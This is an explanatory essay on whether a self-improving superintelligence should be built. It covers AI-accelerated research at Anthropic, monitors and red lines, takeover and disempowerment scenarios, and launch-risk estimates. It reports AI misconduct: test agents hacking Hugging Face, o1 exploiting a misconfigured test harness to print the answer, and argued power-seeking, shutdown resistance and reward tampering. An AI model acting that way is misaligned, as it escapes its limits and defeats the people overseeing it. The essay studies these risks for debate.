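# Should a Self-Improving Superintelligence Be Built? The Decision, the Possible Outcomes and the Governance of Its Use

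## What is being decided, and when

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. No such system exists. Superintelligence is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, although some authors do not separate the two. The most discussed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn. People have argued about this process since 1965, and by 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research was being done by AI systems. If a laboratory can start this process, somebody has to decide whether it should, when, and on whose authority.

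### Three separate questions

People who disagree about superintelligence are often answering different questions. The first is whether anyone can build it. The second is whether anyone can make it safe, which mostly means aligning it so that it pursues what its makers, or people in general, want. The third is whether anyone should build it even if they can make it safe.

The answers to these questions do differ. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" in a post reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In the same article, the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk of superintelligence arriving and instead fears the people who control the software. Wang believes a good outcome is possible but still objects to a "handover" of society to AI. Taken literally, that objection would apply even to a system that treated everyone well.

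The British mathematician I. J. Good briefly addressed feasibility in a 1965 article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted by Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This relies heavily on docility, since humans would need the machine's cooperation before they knew how to control it.

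In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed giving up the most dangerous work in these fields. Atomic bombs were so complex and costly, and their materials so hard to get, that only large governments could build them. Joy thought the newer technologies lacked those barriers. He also learned from the atomic scientists that a project can become hard to stop once it is under way, so people have to think it through before they start.

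In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil asked whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone may one day misuse the same technology. This is a good objection to giving up a whole field, but a weaker one to giving up one kind of system within a field, as the permanent part of the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would require. It applies to such a ban only if weaker AI would not produce the same cures, perhaps later.

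### Where one can say no

A developer can decide not to train the system at all. It can also train the system but not use it inside the laboratory, especially for AI research, or use it internally but not release it to the public. For most products, release is the decision that matters, because they can harm outsiders only after they are sold.

A self-improving system can write code, run experiments and reach other computers while its makers are still testing it, and once it does AI research it can help build its successor. The decision that matters may therefore come a model generation or two before a public release. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating research at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its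 own development?* reports that the models behind the company's faster progress were unreleased, with training runs that ended between July and October. A rule about public release would not have applied to them.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely to come through use within the company than through outside use, and it includes a review before internal deployment. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were at work on its busiest research platform at any given time in August. A monitor checks each action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or more than 20,000 actions. A blocked action was not necessarily dangerous, but models evidently do a lot of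 work inside the company before any customer sees them.

In 2026, agents also reached real systems during tests in several incidents. In one, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and paused some training afterwards. Conitzer notes that observers still disagree about how much blame belongs to the AI and how much to the people who instructed it and built its environment. This disagreement hardly matters for deciding at which stage to say no, because either way a test harmed outsiders with no customer involved.

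A developer that never trains the system has nothing that could escape or leak, while one that trains it but refuses to use it internally has to keep refusing every week, even though the system would speed up everything its staff do. A developer might instead let the system improve itself and keep a human veto over each step. Conitzer doubts that the veto would stay meaningful. Judges already tend to defer to fairly simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and a superhuman system arguing for a still more capable successor would be much harder to overrule.

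### How near the choice is

Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends partly on how the term is defined. METR (2026) found some people applying it to any feedback from AI into AI development, which has existed for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes "full" recursive self-improvement, in which systems can build their own successors entirely, a capability nobody has publicly shown.

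The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is a grade on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that grade or the one below, where AI does large chunks under close direction, and none of it was fully autonomous.

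*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how much AI took part in them, and had a separate Claude model assign the grades. The figure is therefore self-reported and relies on the company's own product as the judge, though the rise is steep enough that some bias in the grading probably would not erase it. Leading a quarter of the work does not imply speeding up progress by a quarter, or by any particular amount, because Claude might lead the easier tasks while the pace depends on tasks that people still do.

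Economists have tried to get at the pace directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's contribution to AI research would keep accelerating progress with no growth in human staff or computing power. Good's inference does not settle this, because new ideas may get harder to find as fast as the machines get better at finding them. In the paper's core model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

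(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The paper sets the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. It measures capability in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index and puts the last factor at about 6.5, so a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds around seven points. For that gain to produce another of the same size, each point must add about 15% to research effort, because seven such increases compound to roughly a threefold rise.

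Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers have since reported a fourfold boost from using Claude. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points would less than double research effort, so the loop would slow down without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true return lower, but they also think the return has been rising. Two of them wrote in their note for METR that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

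Other evidence also suggests that AI working alone does not yet add much. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites several prominent researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Terence Tao, who say that AI picks only low-hanging fruit. METR also gave six AI agents up to $10,000 each to spend on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants had achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps, with each one percent taking an estimated 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. However, the test was hard because they started from a record that people had already optimised heavily.

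Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system in a single prompt to train the largest language model it could. The system did this without further help, but the model was poor, as one would expect with so little computing power. This shows that an AI system can carry out the steps of training a model, but not that it can invent a better method.

The strongest evidence on the other side came in November. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely through human researchers using models as assistants. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to the best internal model put their own productivity at about twelve times what it would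 be without AI. That exceeds the roughly tenfold gain over 16 points that would have been enough to close the loop in the economists' model. But the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the newest models have presumably gained more than 16 points, which would make the productivity gain per point smaller.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's findings either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

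Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In August the company said it had seen no sustained doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February case on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk.

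On 10 November Anthropic changed its answer, stating in a filing for its planned share sale that it had determined that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. A document dated the day before gave the company's view that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns a trend and the earlier document concerns a single model. "No sustained doubling" is therefore no longer the company's overall position, but the doubling has not been publicly demonstrated. METR's central estimate is just short of a doubling, and METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI.

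Forecasts range widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. They also cite Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leaves less than a year. He calls it naive himself, so it should be treated with caution. He also points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so a cautious forecast has recently proved wrong.

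By Anthropic's count, safety work took only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The company cautions that safety research often needs less computing than model training, so this share understates the safety effort by an unknown amount.

### Launch and red lines

Formal models of the decision usually treat launch, the act of starting or releasing such a system, as a single moment when somebody chooses whether to go ahead. Conitzer also models it this way and calls it a convenient abstraction. Anthropic's year had no obvious moment of this kind. Claude's share of the work grew month by month under human supervision, and each extension of its role could look like a small step from the last. A laboratory could therefore pass the important point without anybody having decided to. Not every attempt at self-improvement is a launch, however,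 since anyone can start a process that goes nowhere.

Conitzer observes that whether there is a sharp decision is partly up to us, because people can create one by defining a red line. One candidate is a ban on AI systems designing and training their successors without human involvement. According to Anthropic's figures, its research has not yet reached full autonomy in any area it measured. A line drawn at a doubling of progress is harder to use. Anthropic and METR could disagree about whether the July models had crossed it, and when Anthropic did declare it crossed, it was relying on models that did not yet exist. Someone outside the laboratory also needs to be able to tell whether a red line has been crossed, because the developer is still deciding alone if the evidence consists of redacted data and grades assigned by its own model.

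## What the system might do: take control, leave, destroy itself, or look after people

At an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, a working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The group's suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to guaranteeing that the AI would not launch probes and claim most of the universe for itself. Conitzer, who was in the group, thinks the suggestions varied so much because the members were imagining different outcomes.

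Self-improvement might stall and leave us with AI somewhat better than today's. Conitzer distinguishes three levels the system could reach if it doesn't stall. At the first, it is a much stronger version of current AI that easily hacks computers and proves theorems but reaches the physical world only through existing interfaces. At the second, it acts in the physical world directly, running factories full of robots and perhaps building new ones, but still reasons in terms people can follow. At the third, people can no longer follow its reasoning at all. Conitzer compares asking humans for advice at this level to asking your dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

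Some people reject the third level because they believe humans can eventually understand everything, but Conitzer is not so sure. He suggests that an alien with poor intuitions about everyday mechanics might predict the result of every experiment and still never think of the wheel. He does not know how anyone would show which level to expect.

The levels describe what the system can do, but what happens to people also depends on its goals. Different combinations of capabilities and goals can lead to four outcomes. In a takeover, the system holds decisive power against human wishes. In abandonment, it loses interest in Earth or leaves. In self-destruction, the system destroys itself, or humanity destroys itself first. In benign management, the system holds decisive power and uses it for human good.

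### Takeover

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for such a catastrophe, a diagram engineers use to work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that would produce it. In their scenario, a "seed AI" that can improve itself sets off a series of better systems, and one or more of these become superintelligent. The superintelligence gains an advantage large enough to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

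This can happen only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence is possible by this route, somebody builds the seed AI, containment fails, humans fail to give the system safe goals, the system does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain, but made-up numbers can show how the structure works. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. An optimist can therefore reach a low estimate with only moderate doubts about each step. The lower branches of the tree raise the estimate, because there are many ways to satisfy a single condition. For example, developers can fail to make the system's goals safe by not trying, by starting from a mistaken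 theory, by making a coding error, or by letting an adversary interfere. The conditions are also more likely to hold if others do. A system capable enough to escape containment is probably also hard to deter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate, argued that a system with a decisive advantage could not be deterred at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that we should expect catastrophe if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied this risk for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case step by step.

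The argument starts from the claim that a system can finish a long and difficult task only if it keeps pursuing its goal when its plans go wrong. The chess program Stockfish does this without any feelings about chess. It defends every pawn because that is how its search for a win works. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals in the same way in the physical world, and companies are trying to build systems that do this because such systems are more useful.

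The next claim is that the system's goals will be wrong. Developers train a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nutritious food, but stopped doing so reliably when they invented junk food. A system's goals might likewise match its developers' wishes in training but diverge from them once the system has far more options.

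A system with almost any goal has reasons to seek power. It is less likely to reach its goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal, and more likely to reach it with more energy, materials and computers. These reasons apply even if it has no survival instinct and no dislike of people. MIRI describes three ways this could lead to our deaths. The system may take the resources we live on, kill us because we could build a rival superintelligence, or run industry that makes Earth too hot to live on within months.

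Finally, the system has to win. MIRI asks us to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, and so get about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI accepts that technology would not advance as fast as thought, because experiments still take time. It expects such a system to plan carefully, run many simulations, and work with very small machines or engineered microbes that can run tests quickly.

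This argument is mostly an inference from how goals and training work, and it is hard to test. MIRI argues that a system's behaviour when it has no real chance to seize power is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had one. That is a fair point, but it also means that good behaviour by current models can count for very little against the argument. MIRI would not accept any experiment on today's systems as settling the claim about wrong goals.

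Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacks the lead that self-improvement is supposed to give. He starts from Bostrom's model of how intelligence grows:

rate of improvement = effort put into improvement ÷ resistance to improvement.

If a system puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself, and resistance to improvement stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially because its effort grows with its intelligence. Benthall points out that resistance may grow too, because a system would find the easy improvements first. Suppose there is no outside help, effort equals intelligence, and the rate of improvement is effort divided by resistance. With resistance fixed at 1, a system at intelligence 9 improves at a rate of 9, and one at 99 improves at a rate of 99. If resistance is 1 plus intelligence, the rates are 0.9 and 0.99. They never pass 1, so growth is roughly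 linear.

He then considers prediction, a skill that helps with nearly any goal. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can also calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior, the beliefs it holds before seeing any data, because it would have no grounds for the change. It can keep collecting better data with no fixed limit, but to do that it has to interact with the outside world.

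Benthall says that his argument is not decisive, and it does not rule out I. J. Good's explosion in the important case of a system inside an AI company. Such a system does not have to improve by thought alone, because the company gives it chips and lets it run experiments. The ceilings may also be far above human ability, and even linear growth would eventually reach them. Benthall's argument does weaken the case for a sudden explosion. With slower growth, people would have time to notice a dangerous system and contain it, which is one of the six conditions in the fault tree. The economists' calibration in the previous section also supports slower growth for 2026, since they estimated that the loop would slow down without more people or chips.

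A takeover might not need an intelligence explosion, though. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* considers enormous numbers of AI systems that are each only about as capable as a person. It argues that we ought to worry if a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours and growing fast, tried to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, so we ought to worry about an equally large population of AI systems. This answers Benthall only if the systems work together. If many companies and governments each have their own AI, the systems might check one another. Barrett and Baum list "AI enforcement", in which some systems restrain others, as a possible form of containment.

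Some people would not count a takeover as a loss. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. He asked whether it would really be so bad if AI systems killed us all and took our place. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the replacement might not be conscious and, even if it were, would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, so the future would be empty rather than a better civilisation. They want humanity to build superintelligence someday, but not before anyone understands how to choose its goals.

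### Losing control gradually

Humans could also lose power without any system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in ability or a plot, if AI just becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in most of what they do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so firms have to please people and hire them. A state funded by income tax needs a population that works. If AI does the work, the state can tax AI profits instead and has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented.

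The steps are ordinary. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses to one that does not. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid. Firms that profit from automation spend some of the money on influencing politics and culture, which weakens the institutions that might have slowed them down. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run firms outbid them.

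This route matters to the launch decision because refusing to launch does not rule it out. It could happen at Conitzer's first level, or after self-improvement has fizzled out. Aligning each system with its owner would not be enough to prevent it either, since every owner might get exactly what they asked for while people as a whole lost influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario has people sliding towards disaster without resisting. The scenario's feedback loops all make things worse, whereas in history people have organised, gone on strike, passed laws and changed their minds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of technology opening a door that people still decide whether to go through. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who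 expect AI to displace them may act long before it can.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that the same process weakens the means of coordination. Jedlička is right that they give too little weight to resistance, but he does not show that it would succeed. He concludes that the expectation of superintelligence could itself cause a sharp break in society, which he calls a social singularity. This possibility makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not improve the chances of a good outcome.

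### Abandonment

A system that could take over but has no interest in doing so might leave, either because it wants very little or because it can get what it wants more easily elsewhere. It would have to be at least at Conitzer's second level, because leaving requires building and launching things without us.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes an argument made by some people who want faster AI development, that we would be safe because the solar system is so big. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with collectors and uses all its light. Sparing Earth would mean leaving a gap in the collectors. Earth's disc has an area of πr², where r is Earth's radius, and a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance d has an area of 4πd². With r at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the gap is about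 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sphere's area.

The system would give up only a tiny share of the sunlight by sparing Earth, but Yudkowsky argues that it would still be giving something up. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and his wealth does not mean that he will send you $77. The gap also has to follow Earth round its orbit. If the collectors could not move out of the way and a ring had to stay open all year, the share would rise to about 4 parts in 100,000, or around $7 million of Arnault's money. That is still a small share, but the system would need some reason to give it up.

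The benefits of trade do not guarantee that the system would leave people the sunlight they need. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want thirty hot dogs and thirty buns, and trade cuts the work needed from 26 hours to 25 in one country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It does not show that the system would value what people could make with Earth's sunlight more than what it could make with that sunlight itself. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

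The same reasoning applies to Earth's matter. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay, points out that although the Sun holds vastly more energy than all life on Earth, an indifferent system can take both, as long as living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them. The system would also have a reason to act against us before it left, because we might build a competing superintelligence.

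Yudkowsky's reply would fail if the system cared about us even slightly. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a very small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a little concern would be enough to keep us alive. He accepts this, but says our survival would then depend on whether developers could make the system care, not on the size of the solar system. His logic is right, although slight concern is presumably easier to achieve than full alignment, and a system could pick some up by accident from training on human writing.

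The reply would also fail if the system's goals were limited enough that it took a few gigawatts and stopped. Yudkowsky doubts that training produces such systems, and he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. A program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured part of the test's machinery, and used it to start a new copy of the program in a way that printed the answer. Companies reward this kind of persistence because it solves hard problems. He adds that a lazy system might build an energetic one to do its work, since that could take the least effort.

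A third possibility is that Earth is not worth the trouble. Asteroids offer many of the same materials without weather or strong gravity, and people on Earth might resist. A commenter on the same essay insists that the outcome depends on how much the system would gain by killing us, and sees "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths. Nobody has a good estimate of that gain, so claims that an indifferent system would certainly destroy us, or certainly leave us alone, are unjustified.

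Even if the system really left, that outcome might not last. Yudkowsky remarks that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. So unless the departing system stopped us from trying again, the laboratories would again have to decide whether to launch one.

### Self-destruction

A system may end or disable itself. The best-known way is by tampering with its own reward. Reinforcement learning trains a system with numerical scores, and a capable system might gain control of the score and set it to the maximum. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an idealised agent rewrite what it observes, and argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use it. Such a system would have no further reason to do the task it was given, but it might still be dangerous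 because it would have an incentive to stop anyone from cutting off its reward.

In a 2016 paper, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter studied death in AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. They treat death as a state that gives zero reward forever, so an agent that expects a reward of 0.4 at every step will try to stay alive. If 1 is subtracted from all its rewards, its options while alive stay in the same order, but it now expects −0.6 per step and death, still at zero, becomes its best choice. Nobody can build AIXI, so this shows how a design choice could lead an agent to destroy itself in theory, but it doesn't estimate how often a real system would do so.

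If a real system disabled itself, its makers would probably treat that as a failed training run, change the reward and start again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of disabling itself, the chance that ten in a row would do so is about 0.1%. The makers would keep the first system that continued to run, thereby selecting against self-destruction. At best, the earlier failures would give people more time and teach them something about the design, which helps only if they use the time.

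Humanity could also destroy itself through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, even if every laboratory held off building a superintelligence. If Jedlička is right that the expectation of superintelligence can set off major conflict, the race to build it might also lead to deaths before the system existed. Background dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics are part of the case for building, because a superintelligence with good goals might reduce them, as Barrett and Baum note. They support a launch only to the extent that the system would actually reduce them.

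### Benign management

An outcome in which AI holds power can be good only if the system wants what is good for people, keeps wanting it through every round of self-improvement, and is strong enough to stop other systems and other people from undoing its work. Its makers would have to get its goals right before it gained power, because correcting it afterwards would require its consent.

A superintelligence that cared about people could presumably cure diseases, produce plenty for everyone, prevent wars and stop anyone from launching a worse system. The losses would be harder to measure. People would no longer have the final say over how they were governed, and many would find that the work they took pride in made no difference, since the system could do all of it better.

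Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks the loss is bad enough to make superintelligence a disaster even if it is kind. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow takes this literally. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions, even if it never interferes. The pet of a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only because the owner allows it.

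A government also interferes in people's lives, but on Pettit's account it can do so without dominating them if citizens can challenge its decisions and have the power to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow considers a superintelligence that acts only as an executive, asking people what they want and then carrying it out, and objects that it would still be free to stop asking. He thinks that even a superintelligence certain never to turn against us, because it never wants to, would not be enough. It would have to be incapable of wanting to turn against us, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit.

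Many people would still accept the bargain. Someone whose child is dying may care much more about the cure than about who could in theory have withheld it. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that a superintelligence with decisive power is not a catastrophe in itself, which would place benign management among the best outcomes. They call this assumption contestable, and Sparrow rejects it, on a view that makes benign management a comfortable form of slavery. Progress in alignment would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what matters.

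The risk of error is easier to agree on, because it worries even people who would happily accept a kind ruler. The manager might make a mistake, such as holding on to an idea of human welfare that people later outgrew. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a civilisation stuck for ever with the values of the twenty-first century as outright dystopian, and ask us to imagine that this had happened thousands of years ago. People could not correct a mistake by removing a manager that held decisive power, so it would have to be right about everything important, indefinitely. Sparrow observes that permanently fixing its goals so that it can never turn against us makes this worse, because any mistake in the goals becomes permanent too.

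One possible solution is a powerful system that cooperates when people decide to correct it or shut it down, a property researchers call corrigibility. This is difficult to achieve because, as MIRI argues, a system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist anyone who would stop it from reaching that goal. Persuasion is also a problem, because a superintelligence that never resisted a decision to remove it could still talk people out of making that decision. At Conitzer's third level, even a perfectly corrigible manager might not help, because people would see the world changing without understanding it well enough to know whether anything had gone wrong.

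### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The most familiar list of possible futures is still the twelve that the physicist Max Tegmark described in *Life 3.0* (2017). Most of them fit one of the four outcomes.

| Tegmark's scenario | What happens | Closest outcome here |
|---|---|---|
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans | Takeover |
| Zookeeper | AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Takeover |
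| Descendants | AI replaces humans, who see it as their worthy heir | Takeover, with human consent |
| Benevolent dictator | AI runs society under strict rules that most people welcome | Benign management |
| Protector god | AI helps from hiding, so people still feel in control | Benign management |
| Gatekeeper | AI prevents a second superintelligence and otherwise interferes little | Between management and abandonment |
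| Libertarian utopia | Humans and machines live side by side under property rights | None: they share power |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | None: no AI rules |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use it | None: humans command it |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | None: nobody builds it |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological society | None: nobody builds it |
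| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out before anyone builds it | Self-destruction by humans |

Tegmark has no scenario in which the AI departs or shuts itself down. That makes sense if both usually lead to another attempt, since neither would then be a lasting outcome. The gatekeeper, by contrast, could prevent another attempt while leaving human life almost untouched, though people would depend on it as completely as they would on a dictator. In the zookeeper scenario, people survive under the AI's control, so a low chance of extinction does not imply a low chance of takeover.

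### How likely is catastrophe?

Published estimates range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. *The Problem* also collects estimates from people outside MIRI. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, once said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in August 2023 that the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe was somewhere between 10% and 90%. These people are informed, but they chose to speak about the danger, so their estimates are a poor guide to what the field as a whole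 believes.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second question describes a narrower event, which cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording alone can move the figure by several points. Most of the respondents had no special knowledge of forecasting or catastrophic risk.

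In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events. The median specialist gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument between the groups did little to narrow the gap. Both the survey and the tournament took place before AI systems did a large share of the research at any laboratory, so we can't infer from them what the same people would answer now.

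These surveys also did not ask for launch risk, the probability that launching a superintelligence ends in extinction or a comparable permanent loss. They asked about AI in general, and a respondent might give a low figure because they expected nobody to build a superintelligence in time. Suppose someone answers 5%, and all the danger comes from superintelligence. If they think there is an even chance that anyone builds one, their launch risk is 10%. If they think the chance is only one in ten, their launch risk is 50%. Bostrom's break-even risk, the level at which launching stops being worthwhile for people now alive, is a threshold for launch risk rather than for the survey figure.

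## Weighing the risk for people now alive

Whether the risk of launching a superintelligence is worth taking depends partly on what happens to people if nobody launches one. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case that not building it is deadly too. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say this will happen if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will die within decades. A superintelligence that worked for people might cure the diseases and restore the old to youthful health.

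Critics including Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but a roulette player can avoid the danger by not playing. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient may live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill them, but if it works they gain many years in better health. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

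Surgery is a better analogy than roulette in one important way, because people who refuse to launch are not safe either. The analogy is still flawed, because a surgeon can quote a death rate from earlier operations and nobody has one for superintelligence. A failed launch would also kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a failed operation kills only a patient who consented.

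Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and leaves future generations for later work. He does not claim that this view is the whole of morality. His conclusions are about what would be best if the lives of present people were all that mattered. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

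### Launch now or never

The simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without a launch, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. In the model, a failed launch kills everyone at once.

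If P is the launch risk, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, which means P < 97.1%.

If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − P) × 60 > 40, and the limit on P would fall to 33.3%. If each year after a launch were twice as good as a year now, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

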